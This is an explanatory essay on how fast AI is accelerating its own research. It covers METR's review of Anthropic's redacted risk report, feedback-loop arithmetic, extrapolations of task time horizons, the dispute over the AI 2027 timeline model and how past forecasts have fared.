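In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version of the report, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

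METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its safety policy.

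Part of this dispute comes from two meanings of "twice as fast". Anthropic's August claim compares research with AI to the same research without it. METR's November estimate compares progress now with progress in an earlier period, when the company was also smaller. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the change, AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Both estimates have wide ranges, though, so a company that waited for proof of a figure above two could easily find out too late.

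METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and could say whether its own conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what is driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

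His argument has some force, since competitors would value a list of the most productive uses of AI in research. But the redactions also protect a company that was preparing to go public that month. Critics such as Brinsa object mainly to the delay and the lack of evidence rather than to the estimate. Zvi, who finds the estimate unsurprising, would have liked fewer redactions and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. One compromise would be to let a second independent group see the same data, which would reveal nothing to competitors. If that group reached a similar figure without knowing METR's reasoning, outsiders would have more reason to trust the estimate.

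### Twice as fast, with the loop below the threshold

Suppose that growth in staff, chips and other outside inputs would raise effective compute by 1% on its own. With a loop of strength 0.5, the more capable AI that results lets researchers find another 0.5%. That gain leads to a further 0.25%, and so on. The total is $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2\%$. For a loop of strength $\ell$ below one, the series adds up to

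$$\frac{1}{1-\ell}$$

Feedback of this strength therefore doubles the pace of progress as long as the outside inputs keep growing, but it can't sustain that pace if those inputs stop growing. The last column of the table shows the second case, with $\beta = 1$.

| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace with growing inputs, relative to no loop | Each doubling of efficiency relative to the last, with fixed inputs |
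|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.56 | 2.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.07 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 |

The figures Cunningham and colleagues use imply a feedback strength of 0.56, at which progress would settle at 2.3 times the pace without feedback. If a company stopped hiring and buying chips when efficiency was doubling every four months, the next three doublings would take 5.4, 7.3 and 9.9 months. A loop of this strength, though below the threshold, would therefore produce roughly a twofold pace.

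The strength of the loop can also be calculated from the speed-up. If AI alone sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, the loop has a strength of about 0.4. Even a threefold speed-up due entirely to AI would imply only 0.67. Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 would produce a speed-up of at most 1.25, slightly below the bottom of METR's plausible range. METR's evidence therefore makes his estimate harder to believe, though it could still be right if other causes explain most of what METR saw, or if OpenAI's loop is weaker than Anthropic's.

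This reverse calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that the loop has had the same strength for long enough to take full effect. Each step in the series takes a generation of models, and coding agents have been in wide use for only a few generations. If the loop has strengthened recently, today's pace may not yet reflect the change, and a strength calculated from it would be too low. A twofold pace could also come from a loop that had just crossed the threshold and whose pace was still rising.

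Progress can still be hard to manage when the feedback loop's strength is below one. As the strength rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the long-run pace of progress rises from 2 to 10 times what it would be without feedback. Doubling times would keep shrinking during that rise, even though the process could not sustain itself with fixed inputs.

### Evidence that would show a crossing

Shrinking doubling times alone can't show that a company has crossed the threshold. Todd (2026) gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, so its doubling time fell from about seven months to four. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up largely because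 Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

The gain in research effort over the latest few points on the index would be more informative than the average over 16 points. If capability was rising at 15 points a year, the seven-month rise in reported uplift at Anthropic from 1.25 to 4 works out to a gain of about 13% per point, close to the threshold. If the company was gaining points nearly twice as fast, the gain is about 7% per point. So even if the latest surveys are accurate, they suggest the loop was below the threshold, but not far below it. Randomized trials with successive models would measure this better than surveys. If research output doubled between two models less than 4.5 points apart, and then did so again with the next pair, the loop would be above the threshold on the assumptions used here.

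Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish three kinds of data: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company, how research spending divides between staff, data and the different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produced. With the first two, outsiders could estimate how fast efficiency should have grown given the extra people and chips, and check whether it grew faster. The third would help show whether AI caused any extra growth.

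A company could also test the condition almost directly by giving one research team a fixed staff and a fixed amount of computing power for a year, and changing only the AI models it uses. If the team's algorithms improved by a larger percentage with each new model, even as the work got harder, this would be good evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. The company would have to keep the team from borrowing ideas from colleagues with growing budgets. It would also have to check that the improvements still worked in a full-sized training run, and that the newer models were better at open-ended research as well as at tasks a computer can score.

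## How assumptions move a projected date

No company appears to have published the results of such a test, so anyone who wants a date for more advanced AI has to project one from existing trends. That date depends heavily on assumptions the data can't yet settle.

### From 16 hours to a working year

The longest 50% time horizon that METR's current tasks can measure reliably is 16 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, or one working year, would require a 125-fold increase, which is almost exactly seven doublings. The table counts from an assumed start in April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

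| Assumption | Doublings needed | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days per doubling | 7.0 | 1.7 years | End of 2027 |
| 131 days per doubling | 7.0 | 2.5 years | Autumn 2028 |
| 196 days per doubling | 7.0 | 3.7 years | End of 2029 |
| 131 days at first, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 7.0 | 1.9 years | Early 2028 |
| 131 days at first, each doubling 10% longer than the last | 7.0 | 3.4 years | Summer 2029 |
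| 131 days per doubling, starting from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours | 9.3 | 3.3 years | Summer 2029 |

The first three rows use METR's fits for models released since 2024, 2023 and 2019, and the choice of fit moves the date by two years. The last row requires 80% reliability and starts from a horizon of about a fifth of 16 hours, in line with the gap Kwa and colleagues first found between the 50% and 80% horizons. With the eightfold gap METR estimated for the best public models of early 2026, the wait would be 3.6 years.

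### Where the error comes from

A projected date can be wrong because the trend was fitted poorly, the assumed curve has the wrong shape, the inputs to the feedback loop are inaccurate, or benchmark results don't carry over to real research.

METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts a time horizon of one working year 2.0 to 3.1 years away. That range is about half as wide as the spread in dates from METR's three starting years. Halving or doubling the starting horizon moves the date by 131 days. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon covered 3.7 doublings, or 16 months at this pace.

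The shape of the curve matters more for distant targets. If each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before, the two projected dates for a target of one working year are 1.5 years apart. For a target of ten working years, they are 3.6 years apart. The wait is 2.4 years if doublings shorten, 3.7 years if they stay steady, and 6.0 years if they lengthen.

Extending a trend also assumes that the inputs behind it keep growing in the same way. If a chip shortage halved the horizon's growth rate at the start of 2028, the 131-day trend would take 3.3 years instead of 2.5 to reach a horizon of one working year. A forecaster who models the loop explicitly can also count AI's help twice. In 2026, the AI Futures Project found that its own model had treated today's pace, which already included AI's contribution, as the pace of people working without AI, and had then added that contribution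 again. For example, if AI already makes the horizon grow 1.2 times as fast, applying that factor again to the 131-day trend brings the projected date for a one-working-year horizon forward by five months.

The hardest error to estimate comes from treating a long horizon as the ability to do research. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the researcher expected horizons of hours or days, and gave full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 a chance of just under 30%. Under this forecast, AI could pass a 2,000-hour horizon on one kind of task in 2026 and probably still not be doing AI research by itself two years later.

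80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. More precise horizon measurements on clean tasks wouldn't resolve that question.

### What a simulation's interval covers

A simulation produces an interval of dates that reflects only the uncertainty its modeller included. Suppose someone runs the projection above thousands of times, each time drawing a constant doubling time from METR's range of 107 to 161 days. Nearly every run will reach a working year in 2.0 to 3.1 years. But if each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the wait is 3.4 years, which lies outside the interval because the modeller assumed a constant doubling time in every run.

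The forecasts behind AI 2027 shifted in a similar way. According to AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland's simplest model in April 2025 gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. (A superhuman coder is a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder.) His revised model in May gave a median of 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2052. The upper limit moved 13 years later in a month, mainly because he changed the model.

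A larger revision followed in December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that better modelling, mostly of how AI speeds up research, moved the median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence about AI had moved it. A shift of that size still falls within the wide original interval.

It is sensible for forecasters to allow for such mistakes, but they have to judge how much to adjust because nobody can calculate it. In 2025, Lifland's own median was 2030, later than the December 2028 produced by his preferred model, because he expected the model to have faults he hadn't found. In August 2026 he was still adding time for this reason, though less than before. Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

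### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The best-known criticism of these forecasts is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. The simpler of the two AI 2027 models started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extended it to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland set that horizon at ten years, and his co-author Nikola at a month and a half. This disagreement alone amounts to 6.3 doublings, or 2.3 years at 131 days per doubling.

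In the version titotal objected to most, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. Write $H_0$ for the starting horizon, $T_0$ for the first doubling time and $\alpha$ for the reduction per doubling. The horizon after time $t$ is then

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ the exponent is about $-6.6$, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. This happens at $t = T_0/\alpha$, or 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because many simulation runs used other curves.

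Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter adds nearly 36 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would delay the arrival of a 2,000-hour horizon by more than 13 years, but on the accelerating curve they delay it by only 11 months.

titotal also pointed out that the original simulation allowed no uncertainty in either the starting horizon or the 10% reduction. With only 11 data points, several curves can fit about equally well. Two of titotal's own curves, each with three adjustable numbers, looked almost the same over the past data. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six different curves, none of which titotal endorsed, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

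The AI Futures Project forecasters replied in December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed that many curves fit the data but disputed the objection about the starting horizon. They argued that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If the horizon had been 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the first doubling should take five months, and everything afterwards would happen five months later. Starting from 7.5 minutes but keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months would delay a 2,000-hour horizon by only about five weeks.

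This answers the nanosecond example well, but it also means that the starting horizon and the doubling time have to vary together. The original simulation drew the doubling time at random and kept the horizon fixed. The forecasters replied that adding uncertainty to the horizon would have little effect on the result. That is true of their curve when the doubling time stays the same, but by their own argument it should change with the horizon.

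They also defended the accelerating curve itself, and thought they should have given it more than their original 45% weight. Under METR's definition, they argued, an AI that can do every task at least as well as people, however long the task takes them, has an infinite horizon. To reach infinity with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that long tasks mostly draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned these for a one-year task may need little more for a two-year task.

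titotal doubted that long tasks are easier in this way, because tutorials and examples are much more plentiful for short ones. The argument from infinity is stronger, but it says little about when the doublings begin to shorten. Growth could stay close to exponential until AI was nearly superhuman, which the forecasters consider possible but unlikely.

Lifland tried to estimate the rate from his own programming experience, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing projects of hours with projects of weeks suggested that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. If each doubling time in the illustration above is shorter than the last by these percentages, the waits are 2.0 and 1.1 years. He describes these estimates as weak evidence, and his later model uses a median of 8%.

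Titotal was right about one error in the code. In the model, AI's speed-up of research rose from 1.1 to 8.5, with a halfway value of $\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.1$. Lifland had meant to apply this formula to the speed-up minus one, which gives $1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.9$. Correcting the error made the median date nine months later. After further changes, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

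titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters answered that everyone makes some assumption about timing anyway. Someone who starts law school is betting that the degree will still be useful afterwards. They have a point, and a 30% chance is still high enough to matter for most plans. But a forecast that moves 27 months when people check it closely can support the claim that 2027 was possible much better than it can support any particular year.

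### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contained enough numerical predictions to compare with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, based on category averages. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. The forecasters preferred the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise dominate the result.

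Results varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

The forecast for time horizons looks slightly too slow or much too fast, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

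By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace of AI progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. The forecasters had also dropped older predictions since the first grading, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the new figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up. They calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace stayed at 75%, and in early 2028 if it stayed at 60%.

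Some of the scenario's boldest numbers were for the end of 2026, when AI was projected to make software research 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the overall speed-up of about 1.7 that the forecasters inferred from METR's work at Anthropic, though the two figures measure different things. In the typical simulation run, the 80% horizon also reached about three working weeks by then. Reaching that from the 1.5 hours of early 2026 would take more than six doublings in under a year, or about one every seven weeks, which is faster than any of METR's fitted trends.

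### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

Some influential earlier forecasts erred in the other direction. Cotra estimated when advanced AI would arrive by comparing the compute needed for training with biological benchmarks such as the human brain. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed algorithms improved by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. She based the 30% figure mainly on progress on an old image-recognition task where most of the easy improvements had already been made. Davidson's 2023 model also seems to have had badly wrong inputs. The AI Futures Project reports that correcting them would move the model's median for transformative AI from about 2040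 to about 2030.

More recent forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster recalls predicting in mid-January how far the 50% time horizon would rise that year. By early March, the prediction already looked clearly too low.

Large panels have been cautious too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, said 2028, and the public said 2037. Eight hours is only 2.4 doublings from the 1.5-hour horizon of early 2026. Even at 196 days per doubling, the slowest of METR's fits, AI would reach eight hours in mid-2027. The median expert must therefore have expected a sharp slowdown or given the recent trend little weight.

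Many predictions for 2025 were too bold, so these examples don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single person that year, and that another commentator gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. The same participants underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI doubts that forecasters as a group should change their views much after overestimating benchmark scores.

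### The odds of a threefold acceleration

Fewer forecasts directly address whether automated research will speed up progress. METR (2025) surveyed eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters on this question, in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

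To meet this test, effective compute would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years, doubling about every five weeks, if it grew tenfold a year in the earlier period. The two years must also end before 2029, so the acceleration would have to be under way by about the start of 2027. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at roughly twice the old pace, which would fit only four years of progress into two. That estimate therefore doesn't show that the experts' 20% was too low.

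Participants also gave their odds assuming AI had reached various milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The groups converged almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their answer. Assuming that AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, made little difference to either group's odds, partly because many participants already expected this by 2027. One participant also doubted that such a benchmark captures novelty and open-ended planning. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

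The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when assuming a tenfold acceleration. METR treats all these results as merely suggestive. Eight experts are too few to represent the field, and some participants seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

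### How much a short record can show

*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* warns that a company could reverse a near-term grade by delaying a model for a month, perhaps only for marketing reasons. The measures also tend to rise and fall together, so 15 predictions about one industry provide much less evidence than 15 independent ones. The people who wrote AI 2027 are also grading it, although they publish their calculations.

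A good record of predicting benchmark scores does not necessarily make a forecaster's date for advanced AI more credible. Epoch AI explains that people can agree about how fast scores will rise but disagree about how much those scores reflect general ability. Two forecasters could both predict next year's time horizon correctly and still differ by decades about when AI will run its own research.

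Evidence about the shape of the curve arrives slowly, as the illustration at the start of this section shows. After one year, a 16-hour horizon with an initial doubling time of 131 days reaches about 96 hours if each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, 110 hours if the doubling time stays constant, and 137 hours if each doubling takes 10% less time. The highest and lowest figures are only about half a doubling apart, far less than METR's uncertainty about a single model. After two years, the figures are about 400, 760 and 3,400 hours, which METR could easily tell apart if it had long enough tasks. The horizon in the fastest case would by then have passed the working year.
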